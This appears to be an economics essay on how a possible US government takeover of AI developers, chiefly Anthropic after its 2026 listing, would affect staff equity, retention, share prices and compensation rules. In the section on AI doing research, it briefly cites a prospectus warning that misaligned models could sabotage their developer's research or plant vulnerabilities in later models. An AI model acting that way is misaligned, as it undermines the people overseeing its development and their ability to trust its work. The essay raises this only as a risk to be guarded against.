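The expected payout is 12% less than the $4 million promised. To make up the difference, the company would have to promise about $1.14 million a year. It could also pay the whole $4 million over two years, which would cut the expected loss to about 7%, but the engineer could then leave two years sooner. The fear of a takeover can therefore make staff more expensive, or less tied to the firm, even if no takeover happens.

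Companies can protect staff with a clause that speeds up vesting, called acceleration. Under single-trigger acceleration, a change of control is enough for all the stock to vest at once. Double-trigger acceleration also requires the employee to lose the job, either through dismissal without cause or by resigning for a "good reason" that the contract defines, such as a pay cut or a demotion. (Private companies also use "double-trigger" for RSUs that vest only after both a period of service and a listing or sale of the company, which is a different arrangement.)

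The table shows what the engineer would receive if the state took over the firm just after the first payment, with $3 million still unvested, and paid full price for the stock.

| Terms of the grant | Engineer stays three more years | State dismisses the engineer at once | Engineer quits at once for a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unvested stock cancelled | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Single-trigger acceleration | $3m immediately | $3m immediately | $3m immediately |
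| Double-trigger acceleration | $1m a year | $3m immediately | Nothing |
| Conversion into cash claims, no acceleration | $1m a year | Nothing | Nothing |

Single-trigger acceleration restores the full $4 million but removes the engineer's financial reason to stay. Cancellation also removes that reason, and probably angers the engineer. Double-trigger acceleration gives the engineer more reason to stay and is less likely to cause anger, which is why buyers of ordinary companies tend to prefer it.

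However, this protection helps only people who are willing to work for the new owner. A researcher who would resign rather than work for the state gets no more from it than from cancellation, so their grant is still worth $3.52 million. "Good reason" clauses normally cover changes to the employee's own pay and duties, but not a decision to drop limits on military use, which is the kind of decision most likely to make researchers at Anthropic resign. Staff could negotiate for a wider clause, but it would make the firm harder for the state to run.

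If the state buys every share, there may be no stock left to deliver to staff. One solution is to convert each unvested share into a claim to cash at the takeover price, payable on the original date. The staff then depend on the compensation share, c, just as the owners do. If the state paid half of the firm's value, the engineer's grant would be worth about $3.76 million before a takeover. A slow valuation would also make the claims less effective at keeping staff, because few AI researchers would turn down a rival's offer while the value of their claims was still undecided. Arbitrators took until January 1913 to price the British telephone network, a year after the state had taken it over.

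The state can instead offer new retention pay after the takeover, whatever the old contracts said, and concentrate the money on the people it needs. But this doesn't help firms recruit before the takeover, because an engineer choosing an employer today can't rely on a bonus that a future official might not offer.

### What Anthropic's staff own

Anthropic's 5,300 employees held stock worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, when the company went public on November 19, 2026 (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*). Individual holdings varied widely. *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (IANS, 2026) puts about 96% of the staff above $1 million, nearly 2,800 people above $10 million and around 600 above $100 million.

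Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four-fifths of its staff at the listing had joined within the previous two years. If their first grants vest evenly over four years, a common period, more than half of each grant was still unvested at that point. These newer employees have a strong financial reason to stay and the most to lose from a takeover that cancels unvested stock. Early employees have had longer to earn their shares, so more of them can afford to choose whether to stay.

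The listing also lets staff reduce their exposure. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day, and they can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. At the offer price, someone with $44 million of stock could turn nearly $20 million into cash, before tax, and a takeover of Anthropic would not affect that money. Having the cash would also make it easier to resign. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo raised the question of whether staff would leave in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, though the question then had nothing to do with the government.

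Whether a takeover would speed up vesting depends on how the company's agreements define a change of control. Anthropic filed its equity plans and severance agreements with its prospectus, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). American plans commonly define a change of control as a purchase of more than half the votes, a merger or a sale of nearly all the assets. A full nationalization would meet that definition, and a seizure of the founders' special share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote, might too. But if officials ran the company through orders, as British ministers ran the Scunthorpe steelworks for fifteen months, they would have control without buying anything, and staff shares might not vest any sooner.

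Anthropic also gives all employees except the co-founders Class E stock, which carries votes on limited matters but no claim on profits. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that elects most of the board. A government that took over only the trust's powers could therefore still face opposition from inside the company. But employees who join a competitor lose their Class E stock, so anyone who moved to OpenAI in protest would lose their vote.

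### When the state sets the pay

The United States has some experience of controlling pay at companies with highly paid, mobile staff. In late 2008 the Treasury began buying shares in banks through the Troubled Asset Relief Program. These were mostly preferred shares without ordinary votes, so the state did not take the banks over, but it still gained control over pay. A law of February 2009 barred banks with at least $500 million of aid from giving bonuses, other than restricted stock, to their five senior executives and 20 next best-paid employees. That stock could make up at most a third of their annual pay and could not fully vest until the bank had repaid the government.

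The rules also banned "golden parachutes" (payments for leaving) for senior executives and the next five best-paid employees. The Treasury's definition included payments triggered by a change of control. If the state also changes the law when it takes over a firm, the most senior staff may therefore not benefit from a clause that accelerates vesting after a change of control.

Linus Wilson and Yan Wendy Wu tested in 2012 whether pay limits drove banks out of TARP. They compared banks that left in 2009 with banks that stayed, allowing for differences in size, capital and troubled loans. Banks that had paid their chief executives highly in 2008 were significantly more likely to leave early. This fits bankers' complaints at the time, although highly paid executives may also have run banks that were stronger in ways the data did not capture. In June 2009 alone, ten large banks received permission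 to repay $68 billion. An AI developer that had sold the government a small stake might similarly buy it back to escape pay limits, but a nationalized developer could not.

Seven companies that received exceptional aid, among them Citigroup, Bank of America and the insurer AIG, came under stricter pay controls. Kenneth Feinberg, a Treasury official, individually set the pay of each company's 25 best-paid employees. In October 2009 he cut their cash pay by more than 90% on average and their total pay by about half. By then, only 14 of Bank of America's top 25 and 13 of AIG's were still at their companies. About 85% of the people whose pay he set were still with their companies the following spring.

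Neither figure isolates the effect of the pay restrictions, because nobody compared these executives with similar ones whose pay was unrestricted. Some of the early leavers would have gone anyway after a merger or a bad year, and those who stayed may have had the fewest other offers. Finance was shedding jobs in 2009, whereas AI developers are bidding against one another for researchers, so a pay cut of the same size would probably drive more people out of an AI firm.

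The European Union later introduced a milder rule, which from 2014 limited bankers' bonuses in proportion to their salaries. Stefano Colonnello, Michael Koetter and Konstantin Wagner compared executives affected by the rule with others. They found that turnover rose, but mainly among chief executives of poorly performing banks, and that banks made up for smaller bonuses with higher salaries. Staff may accept limits on how they are paid if their employer can still pay them in another way.

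Voters may object to retention bonuses at a firm the state has taken over. AIG, in which the US government held nearly 80%, paid about $165 million in retention bonuses in March 2009 to staff in the unit whose losses had led to its rescue. It owed the money under contracts signed before the rescue. New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, found that 73 people had received $1 million or more and that 11 of them had already left. Within days the House of Representatives voted 328 to 93 to tax such bonuses at 90%, though the Senate never passed the bill.

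Keeping AI researchers would cost little compared with the value of the firm. Paying 500 of them $20 million each would cost $10 billion a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's value at its listing. But a government would have to defend those salaries in public. It would help that the researchers had not recently caused an economic crisis, but a president who had taken over a company in the name of the people might still not want to make its staff richer.

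### The OpenAI letter of 2023

Staff at an AI developer have threatened to leave together once before. On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Microsoft had offered to hire them all and match their pay. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return under a mostly new board.

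The letter is good evidence that staff can organize within a weekend and that a board has little left to run without them. It is less clear how many would have left. They risked little by signing, and refusing may have been awkward once most colleagues had signed. Many also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion.

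A threat by staff to leave is less likely to sway a government than four directors of a nonprofit, because a government can wait out a short crisis. Microsoft's offer of jobs made the threat to the directors believable. After a takeover of one developer, rivals could make a similar offer, unless officials pressed them not to. If the state took over every frontier developer at once, researchers who refused to work for it would have to go abroad, join a smaller company or stop doing frontier research.

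### Would the staff leave, and would that stop a takeover?

In a scenario invented by jhallard, a former insider, the government compels a lab to remove a model's refusals. Employees stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves, and the job takes twice as long as usual. Nobody stages a walkout, but three or four important people then leave within a month, beginning with senior alignment researchers, who have strong convictions and enough money to give up unvested stock. Their departure forces reorganizations that slow down other teams. Later the stock falls, and the people who came for the money leave too. The scenario is a guess without data behind it, but it fits the distribution of wealth at Anthropic. Retention pay works poorly on someone who already has $100 million, and Fore reports that the company has increasingly tried to hire people who care more about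 the work than the money.

The state has other ways to keep people. It can tie visas to jobs at approved labs, which would put pressure on the many researchers who hold visas to stay. Security clearances can confine the most interesting work to those labs, and the secrecy duties that come with them continue after the job ends. But clearances also shut out foreigners, and the June order on foreign users suggests how quickly officials might separate a lab from part of its own staff.

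Contracts are a weaker way to keep staff. American courts do not order people to keep working for an employer, though they can stop someone from taking trade secrets to a new employer. Congress could override California's ban on non-compete agreements. jhallard points out that none of this makes a resentful researcher work hard.

Appeals to duty may achieve more, at least in a crisis. Scientists joined the Manhattan Project for modest pay because they feared a German bomb, yet many of the leading ones returned to their universities within months of the war's end. The government then kept Los Alamos going by having the University of California employ its scientists, so civil service pay scales did not apply to them. A nationalized AI lab could use the same arrangement. An appeal to duty would be most persuasive to staff who believed the emergency was real, and least persuasive to those who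 had joined a company because it refused certain military work.

How much the fear of losing staff deters a government from a takeover depends on what the government wants. Suppose a takeover costs $50 billion, and control of the developer is worth $100 billion to the state if the research team stays. If the team leaves, control is worth $30 billion, because the state would still have the data centers and the current models. The takeover is then worthwhile only if the chance that the team stays exceeds about 29%. But officials who want to stop a dangerous project may not mind losing the people who were running it. They would worry more about where those people went next, which is a reason to take over several labs together or to restrict travel and employment.

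The terms of staff stock also affect this calculation. Double-trigger vesting gives employees a reason to stay through a takeover, which makes the firm more useful to the state and may raise p. Single-trigger vesting lets everyone leave with their money, which makes a takeover less attractive but also gives staff less reason to fight one. Owners choosing between them would have to guess which effect is larger, because there is no evidence from AI firms.

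### When AI does the research

Staff have this power because AI firms cannot build the next model without them, and the firms are trying to change that. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic merges more than 80% of its production code through Claude and that its engineers ship eight times as much code a day as they did in 2021–24. Nolan quotes the company's prospectus, which says its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise.

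Jhallard thinks the last 50 people in a lab might keep enormous influence because nothing can replace their judgment about what to build, as distinct from their ability to write code. Jhallard also thinks the number of such people might instead shrink faster than anyone expects. A lab with few of them would be easier to coerce, so a patient government might do best to wait.

In the example above, if the firm would be worth more than $50 billion to the state without its team, a takeover is worthwhile even if the whole team leaves. Automation could make the firm that valuable without its team, but the state would then be relying on systems that few remaining people understood. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that misaligned models could undermine its own research or introduce vulnerabilities into later models. Experienced staff are most likely to notice such problems, and a government that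 had driven them out might not realise what expertise it had lost until something went wrong.

New recruits bear some of this risk now, because a four-year grant ends when their bargaining power may be much weaker. If the yearly chance of a takeover rose from 2% in the first year to 5%, 10% and 15% in the next three, and a takeover cancelled unvested stock, the engineer would have a 71% chance of receiving the last $1 million. An engineer who expected this would ask for more of the pay in the first two years, or for cash.

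## How investors price the risk of a takeover

Investors who fear a takeover can protect themselves by paying less for a firm's shares. The firm then has to sell a larger stake for each dollar it raises, which can make investment more expensive even if its managers don't fear a takeover.

### Takeover risk as a higher required return

Investors in a risky company may require a return, r, of 10% a year. Part of it comes from the cash the company earns for its owners next year, and the rest from growth in the share price, g. If the hazard rate of a takeover is h and the state repays a share c of the price, investors also expect to lose h × (1 − c) of their money each year. They get the return they require when

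next year's cash flow / price + g − h × (1 − c) = r

which gives

price = next year's cash flow / (r + h × (1 − c) − g)

The risk therefore has the same effect as adding h × (1 − c) to the required return. With 5% growth and no takeover risk, the company is worth 1/0.05, or 20 times next year's cash flow. If h is 3% and the state would repay half, this adds 1.5 percentage points and the company is worth about 15.4 times next year's cash flow, or 23% less.

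The same risk costs a fast-growing company more, because more of its value lies in years that its owners may not reach:

| Yearly growth | Price without takeover risk (times cash flow) | Price with the risk | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 8.7 | 13% |
| 5% | 20 | 15.4 | 23% |
| 8% | 50 | 28.6 | 43% |

These figures also depend on how long the risk lasts and how the state sets compensation. If the risk disappears after five years, the company growing at 5% loses only about 6% of its value. The formula assumes that the state pays half of the market price, which fear of a takeover has already lowered. If the state instead paid half of what the company would be worth without that fear, the price would be about 16.3 times cash flow, a fall of 19%.

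Analysts can easily count the risk twice. When valuing foreign investments, many add to the discount rate the whole gap between the interest rates on a country's dollar bonds and on US Treasury bonds. *Political risk spreads* (Bekaert, Harvey and colleagues, 2014) points out that this gap also reflects the economy and how easily investors can sell the bonds. It uses political risk ratings to estimate how much of the gap is due to politics. This method offers little help with a takeover in the United States, because US bonds are the benchmark.

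### Why a capability trigger costs more than its probability suggests

The formula applies when a takeover is equally likely whether the company does well or badly, but a capability trigger would mostly affect companies that had done extremely well.

Suppose a developer has a 90% chance of being worth $1 trillion and a 10% chance of building a model that makes it worth $10 trillion. Its expected value is $1.9 trillion. The state would take it over in half of the successful cases and pay $2 trillion. The expected value is then

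0.90 × $1tn + 0.05 × $10tn + 0.05 × $2tn = $1.5tn

A 5% overall chance of a takeover has removed $400 billion, or 21% of the value. If the state took over developers at random with the same 5% probability and repaid the same fifth of their value, the loss would be 4%. An investor who saw the 21% discount and wrongly assumed that takeovers were random would estimate the chance of one at 26%.

The state could pay the owners far less than their company is worth and still look generous. The shares trade at $1.5 trillion until the model succeeds, so a payment of $2 trillion is a third more than that market price. But the company is worth $10 trillion by the time the state pays. A rule requiring the state to pay the market price would protect the owners only if it used a price from after investors had learned of the success. Even that price would be too low if investors already expected the takeover.

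### What happened to share prices when nationalization looked likely

Economists use event studies to measure how news affects a company. They estimate how far its shares would have moved with the market that day and attribute any difference from the actual move to the news. This method works best when the news is sudden and nothing else happens to the company at the same time.

Britain's Labour Party promised in May 2017 to nationalize the water companies and energy networks. The listed water companies lost roughly a third of their market value between that spring and early 2018, but the fall is poor evidence of how much investors feared Labour. Interest rates were also rising, and the water regulator signalled in December 2017 that it would allow much lower returns from 2020.

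The election of December 12, 2019 is a better test. The exit poll, published after the stock market had closed, pointed to a large Conservative majority. The main listed water and energy companies opened roughly 5–10% higher the next morning. Part of the rise was unrelated to nationalization, because the result also settled whether Britain would leave the European Union. An index of medium-sized British companies rose 3.4% that day.

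If relief about Labour accounted for a 5% rise, and investors had put the chance of a Labour government at 25%, they must have expected such a government to reduce the companies' value by about 19%. If they had put the chance at 15%, the expected reduction would be about 32%. Both figures include the possibility that a Labour government might have failed to carry out its plan, or might have cut the prices the companies charged without buying them, so they don't measure the loss from nationalization alone.

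Investors also had to guess the compensation. Labour planned to pay with government bonds at a value set by Parliament, and it listed possible deductions for things such as pension deficits and past "asset stripping". Shortly before the election, the press reported that National Grid had put much of its British business under holding companies in Hong Kong and Luxembourg, and that the energy company SSE had used one in Switzerland. Investment treaties might have entitled these holding companies to fair compensation. Owners can thus raise the compensation, c, which makes the share price a worse guide to the chance of a takeover.

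Chile's president, Gabriel Boric, announced on the evening of April 20, 2023, that the state would take a controlling share in future lithium projects. He promised to respect existing contracts, which ran until 2030 for the Chilean company SQM and until 2043 for the American company Albemarle. The next day SQM's shares in New York fell by nearly 19% and Albemarle's by about 10%.

The contract dates help to interpret these falls. At a 10% discount rate, and with level profits, the years after 2030 would account for 48% of a mine's value in April 2023, but the years after 2043 for only 14%. If SQM had owned nothing but the mine, its fall would mean that investors expected to lose a further 40% or so of the profits after 2030. Albemarle's fall is harder to explain this way, because the company also had large operations in Australia and the United States. Either investors expected its Chilean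 profits to grow quickly, or they thought Chile might interfere before 2043.

Investors waited more than a year to learn what the plan would cost SQM. In May 2024 the company agreed to give Codelco, a state mining company, just over half of a joint venture that could produce lithium until 2060. SQM lost control but gained a share of 30 more years of production, so the size of its loss depended on terms that nobody knew when its shares fell.

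Investors sometimes act before the public hears any news. *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (Arindrajit Dube, Ethan Kaplan and Suresh Naidu, 2011) studied companies whose property had been nationalized by foreign governments and that stood to get it back if US-backed coups succeeded. When American officials secretly authorized a coup, the shares of a fully nationalized company rose an average of 9% more than expected over four days, and more than 13% over 16 days. These secret decisions accounted for more of the total gain than the coups themselves, presumably because some investors had inside information. An event study of public news alone would have missed most of the effect.

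In each of these cases, the chance of losing property changed on a particular date, and share prices responded. The size of the response depends on how much compensation owners expect, so an investor in AI cannot use the percentage changes from these cases to estimate how far AI shares would move.

### What Anthropic tells its shareholders

Anthropic published its prospectus (Form S-1) on October 26, 2026. Its risk section is almost 70,000 words long, compared with under 16,000 in Meta's prospectus (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

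Nolan reports that the prospectus warns of nationalization, but it may still omit the narrower risk that concerns Porcaro, a cheap seizure of control. Neither Nolan nor Porcaro gives the probability or the amount of compensation that an investor would need to adjust the price.

Some of the other warnings concern political risks that could cost shareholders money without any takeover. Nolan reports that the Pentagon dispute might lead customers to put off buying Anthropic's products or demand extra protection in their contracts. That would reduce the cash flow in the pricing formula but leave h unchanged.

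Anthropic also warns that a serious accident involving any developer's AI could bring "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Netscape's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). Buying shares in several AI developers would therefore do little to protect an investor if one accident led the government to take over the whole industry, though it would spread the risk that one chief executive quarrels with the president.

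### Seizing only the controlling shares

Porcaro starts with a company that has 100 million ordinary shares worth $2 each. The government could take all of them for $200 million, or take 51% for $102 million and still choose the directors. To choose Anthropic's directors, it might need to take only the two special shares held by the trust and the founders' company. Anthropic says in its amended prospectus that it expects these two holders together to be able to "elect all members of our board of directors".

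The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" for property the government takes. Porcaro thinks a court might set a low price because neither share has a claim to profits. The ordinary shareholders would keep their shares, and they might struggle to prove a loss if the government ran the business much as before. They also bought into a public benefit corporation, and Anthropic warned them that the trust might act against their financial interests.

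Some older case law supports a low price. In a 1910 case about land in Boston, the Supreme Court held that compensation depends on what the owner loses, not on what the taker gains. The founders and trustees would lose great power but no right to profits.

The argument has several legal weak points, some of which Porcaro concedes:

- **Authority.** The president might need Congress to approve the seizure. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no law allowed it. The Defense Production Act once included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, found the law ambiguous even on the Pentagon's more limited demands.
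- **The price of control.** Companies that buy a listed rival commonly pay 20–40% more than its market price, partly to gain control. If a court valued control of Anthropic at 20% of its $1.4 trillion target valuation, the two shares would cost $280 billion.
- **The other shareholders.** They could argue that the government had in effect taken the whole company. This would be easiest to prove if it shut the business down. After the government took over a coal mine in 1943 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that it had to compensate the company, even though it never took ownership. But the government had taken that mine from the company itself, whereas at Anthropic it would be voting as a shareholder.
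- **Novelty.** Porcaro expects courts to be skeptical of a seizure designed to avoid paying for a company. Shareholders would certainly sue, and engineers might leave before the case was over.

An investor has to guess both how the government would run the company and how much compensation it would pay, because the low price of the two shares would not determine how much ordinary investors lost. If their shares fell by 30% after the seizure and they received no compensation, they would keep 70% of their money, so c would be 0.7 for them. If the government stopped selling the models, their shares might become almost worthless, but they would have a much stronger claim in court.

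Other developers have similar structures. OpenAI's nonprofit parent owns 26% of the company's stock but appoints the entire board, and Mark Zuckerberg has 61% of the votes at Meta with about 13% of the stock. To control Meta, a government would have to take Zuckerberg's shares, which do carry a claim to profits. It would owe at least their market value, so the discount would be much smaller than at Anthropic.

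### The events of June and July

An event study of the Commerce Department's June order would need a share price, but Anthropic's shares did not start trading until November. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that the company had submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus to regulators that day. OpenAI was also private in July, when Sam Altman's proposal to give the state shares in AI companies became public.

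Analysts' valuations are poor evidence of how investors price the risk of a takeover. In a June assessment based on a valuation of $965 billion, PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic on five dimensions, none of which was labelled as state takeover. It gave the company's governance a score of 8, which could fall to 5.5 or rise to 8.5 once the prospectus appeared, because the founders' control and the trust's future were uncertain.

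Amazon's shares traded in June, and Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, but any effect on its share price would be hard to detect. Suppose an investor worth $2.5 trillion owns $150 billion of Anthropic stock. A 10% fall in Anthropic's value would reduce the investor's value by 0.6%, which is well within a share price's normal daily movement.

The publication of the prospectus would have been a poor event to study even if the shares had been trading. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) had reported one of the main political warnings on October 3, more than three weeks earlier. In *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, Kedrosky (2026) observes that most of what attracted attention in the prospectus had leaked weeks earlier.

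### Why the share price does not reveal the chance of a takeover

On November 19 Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares closed 17% higher, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. They fell below the offer price within a week, according to Thomas Terrats's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026), but by December 4 they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

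In the example with 5% growth and half the price repaid, a fall in the hazard rate from 4.5% to zero would raise the share price by 45%. But changing expectations about revenue are a likelier explanation for Anthropic. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, so investors on the first day valued the company at about 26 times its annualized revenue. Most of the price therefore depended on future growth. About 80% of revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay by usage, Kedrosky notes, and they can cut back quickly.

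Even a steady price would not reveal the takeover probability, because very different beliefs can produce the same price. All the numbers in this table are invented except the first-day valuation:

| Expected value without a takeover | Chance of a takeover | What the state would pay | Resulting price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.75tn | None | Nothing to pay | $1.75tn |
| $1.75tn | 50% | Full value | $1.75tn |
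| $2.19tn | 20% | Nothing | $1.75tn |
| $2.19tn | 40% | Half of the value | $1.75tn |
| $2.19tn | 5%, and only if the firm becomes worth $10tn | $1.25tn | $1.75tn |

An investor would need the other two numbers to calculate the probability, and market data include neither. Investors' willingness to buy $81 billion of stock is some evidence that they did not expect a large uncompensated loss soon, but it is just as consistent with a belief that the state would pay well.

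Investors' attitudes to the risk of a takeover also depend on how their other investments would be doing at the time. If a takeover came during a war, those investments would probably be falling too, so investors would pay extra to avoid the loss. If it followed a breakthrough that had sharply raised the price of most of their other shares, they might mind the loss less. The discount could therefore be larger or smaller than the expected loss, even if every investor agreed on p, V and C.

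Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, can isolate the odds of a single event, but only if someone sets up a market for it. The markets Mowshowitz cites track Anthropic's value, and their estimate fell about 4% after the third-quarter revenue figure came out. Like share prices, they combine takeover risk with everything else that affects the company. A bet that paid only after a takeover would give a more direct estimate of p, provided its terms defined a takeover precisely. For British Steel, a bet on state control should have paid in April 2025, but a bet on state ownership should not have paid until July 2026.

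Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, researchers can do an event study of the next sudden government order. Suppose the shares fall 6% more than the market and lost sales explain one percentage point of that. The other five points would reflect a greater fear of a takeover. If investors expected no compensation, they would have raised their estimate of the probability of a takeover by about five percentage points. They would have raised it by about ten if they expected to get half their money back.

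## Whether full compensation makes firms invest too much

Owners who expect the state to pay full value for their firm invest as if there were no risk of a takeover. This can waste money if the takeover would destroy what they build. *Uncompensated Takings*, a law review article, gives the example of a landowner who can spend $4,000 on an improvement worth $5,000. There is a 50% chance that the government will take the land for an airport as soon as she finishes, and the airport has no use for the improvement. Its expected value is therefore $2,500, which is $1,500 less than it costs. She won't build it if the government would pay nothing for it, but if the government would pay its full value, she gains $1,000 whether or not the land is taken, so she builds it and taxpayers bear the loss.

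People do less to avoid a loss when someone else will pay for it, a problem economists call moral hazard. *The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) finds in a formal analysis that when the government's decision does not depend on what the owner builds, paying nothing is efficient and paying full value is not. *Regulatory Takings* (Miceli and Segerson, 2011) explains that any fixed sum works as well as zero, because the owner cannot increase it by building more.

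In the square-root example, the firm is worth V = 2A√k and the takeover probability is 20%. If a takeover would destroy the firm's work, an extra dollar of investment benefits society only in the 80% of cases without a takeover. The efficient level of investment is therefore 0.64A², or 64% of the no-risk level. Owners who expect a fixed payment choose this same amount. Owners who expect full compensation invest A², which is 56% too much. If A is 10, they invest $100 billion instead of $64 billion. The extra $36 billion produces $32 billion of value on average, so the waste is $4 billion.

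There is little evidence that owners overbuild in practice. *Uncompensated Takings* points out that critics of compensation offer few real examples, and suggests that owners seldom know the odds of a taking well enough. The $4,000 improvement is worth building if the chance is 15% but not if it is 25%, and few owners could tell the difference. Those who could would often build somewhere else, because the government usually doesn't pay for profits lost while they rebuild. AI developers seldom know the odds well enough either, but they are less able to build elsewhere, because an American developer can't easily move its whole business out of the federal government's reach.

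### Halting the work or continuing it

If the state would keep using what it takes, the conclusion reverses. Let u be the share of the firm's value that would survive in the state's hands. Society gains from another dollar of investment until

(1 − p) × V′ + p × u × V′ = 1

Owners who receive a share c of the firm's value follow the same condition with c in place of u, so they invest efficiently when c equals u. Blume and his co-authors' result is the case where u is zero. If u is one, full compensation is efficient and a fixed payment leads to too little investment.

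The table compares the rules when A = 10 and the probability of a takeover is 20%. It leaves out what the public gains from the takeover itself, such as greater safety, on the assumption that this gain is the same in every row.

| What the state would pay | Investment ($bn) | Expected net value to society if the state halts the work ($bn) | If the state continues it at full value ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
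| Full value of the firm | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| A refund of the investment | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Half of the firm's value | 81 | 63 | 99 |
| A fixed $160 billion | 64 | 64 | 96 |

If the state is equally likely to halt or continue the work, paying half of the firm's value gives the best average result. For a firm worth $180 billion, the state could add a fixed $90 billion so that the owners lose nothing. Each extra dollar of value would still add only 50 cents to the payment.

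Whether the state would halt the work depends on why it steps in. Officials who fear a model may shut it down, as the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to do in June, while officials who want a share of the profits would keep the firm running. Also in June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the federal government take 50% of the stock of major AI producers. Somin (2026) replies in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* that the Constitution requires payment for half a business just as it does for a whole one. In the example, owners who saw a 20% chance of losing half their stock without payment would invest $81 billion. The efficient level would be $100 billion, because the work would continue.

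Full compensation can also make a firm invest too much in some assets but not in others. If the state halts a dangerous model, other companies can still use the firm's chips and data centers, so full compensation for these assets encourages the right amount of investment. Research that is useful only for the halted model loses its value, so full compensation for it would encourage too much investment.

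Legal tests don't follow this logic consistently. Miceli and Segerson describe a proposal by the legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld that the state should pay when it puts property to use, but not when it stops the owner from using it. This roughly fits the economics. But Porcaro thinks that if the government seized 51% of a company with a single class of stock, the remaining shareholders would have a stronger case for compensation if the government shut the company down than if it kept the business running.

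### Governments that take too much

Cheap takeovers can tempt governments to carry out too many. Suppose that halting a $160 billion firm's work would benefit the public by $120 billion. The takeover would leave society $40 billion worse off, but officials who counted only government spending as a cost would go ahead if they had to pay nothing, or even half the firm's value. Having to pay in full would stop them. Blume and his co-authors call this narrow view "fiscal illusion" and accept that it may justify compensation.

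Fischel and Shapiro (1989), in *A constitutional choice model of compensation for takings*, ask what compensation rule citizens would choose before knowing whose property the government would take. If the government serves only a majority, partial compensation is best, because it balances owners' overinvestment against the government's excessive taking. Fischel (1996), in *The Political Economy of Just Compensation*, treats the military draft as another taking for which the government pays too little. An army that underpays conscripts has reason to use people where it would otherwise buy equipment.

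This argument for compensation is weaker when officials care less about money than about politics or winning a war. In a less urgent takeover, officials would find a bill of more than $1 trillion hard to ignore.

Economists have proposed several rules that would discourage both overinvestment and excessive taking:

- **A fixed payment at the efficient value.** The state pays what the firm would be worth if its owners had invested efficiently, which is $160 billion in the example where it halts the work. The owners can't raise the payment by investing more, and officials still face the full cost.
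- **Payment only for inefficient takeovers.** Miceli and Segerson (1994), in an earlier article also called *Regulatory Takings*, propose that the state pay full value if the public gain is less than the firm's efficient value, and nothing otherwise. Officials then avoid takeovers that gain the public only $120 billion. The owners expect any takeover to be unpaid, so they invest $64 billion.
- **Payment only to efficient owners.** Under another of their rules, the state pays in full unless the owners have overinvested. Owners who invest $64 billion are sure of $160 billion, a profit of $96 billion. If they invest $100 billion and forfeit compensation, their expected profit is only $60 billion.
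- **Payment based on the public's gain.** Hermalin (1995), in *An Economic Analysis of Takings*, finds that efficient compensation depends on what society gains from the takeover. The state can pay the owners that amount, or it can take the firm for nothing but let them keep it by paying that amount.

The two versions of Hermalin's rule have the same effect on investment when owners can't influence the public's gain from a takeover, but opposite effects when that gain comes from avoiding harm the firm itself would cause. Suppose a more reckless design raises that harm from $120 billion to $200 billion. Owners would receive more compensation for the reckless design if the state pays them for the harm a takeover avoids, but would owe more if they have to pay to keep the firm. Only the second version is therefore suitable for a dangerous AI model.

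All four rules require information that a court would struggle to obtain. The first and third depend on the efficient level of investment, and the second and fourth on the public's gain. Officials would also have reason to exaggerate the danger if a high estimate of it let them avoid paying.

### Private insurance instead of compensation

Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argues that the risk of a change in government policy is much like other risks, which people normally leave to markets. Private insurers could cover it for a premium. Kaplow (1989), in *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action*, uses a formal model to show that insurance and compensation affect investment differently, because insurers charge owners more when they have more to lose, while government compensation costs owners nothing extra when they build more. With a 20% chance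 of a takeover, insuring another dollar of value costs 20 cents, so owners keep only 80 cents of it and invest $64 billion. Kaplow adds that many shareholders spread their money across companies and may not need insurance.

This case for insurance holds only if the takeover would destroy the investment. If the state would keep using it, owners who pay premiums invest too little, because they count the value that would pass to the state as a loss.

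Insurers also could not cover the takeover of a frontier developer. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Covering a takeover of the company would require nearly a thousand times the settlement amount. According to *Uncompensated Takings*, insurers would also lobby against takings, including ones that would benefit the public.

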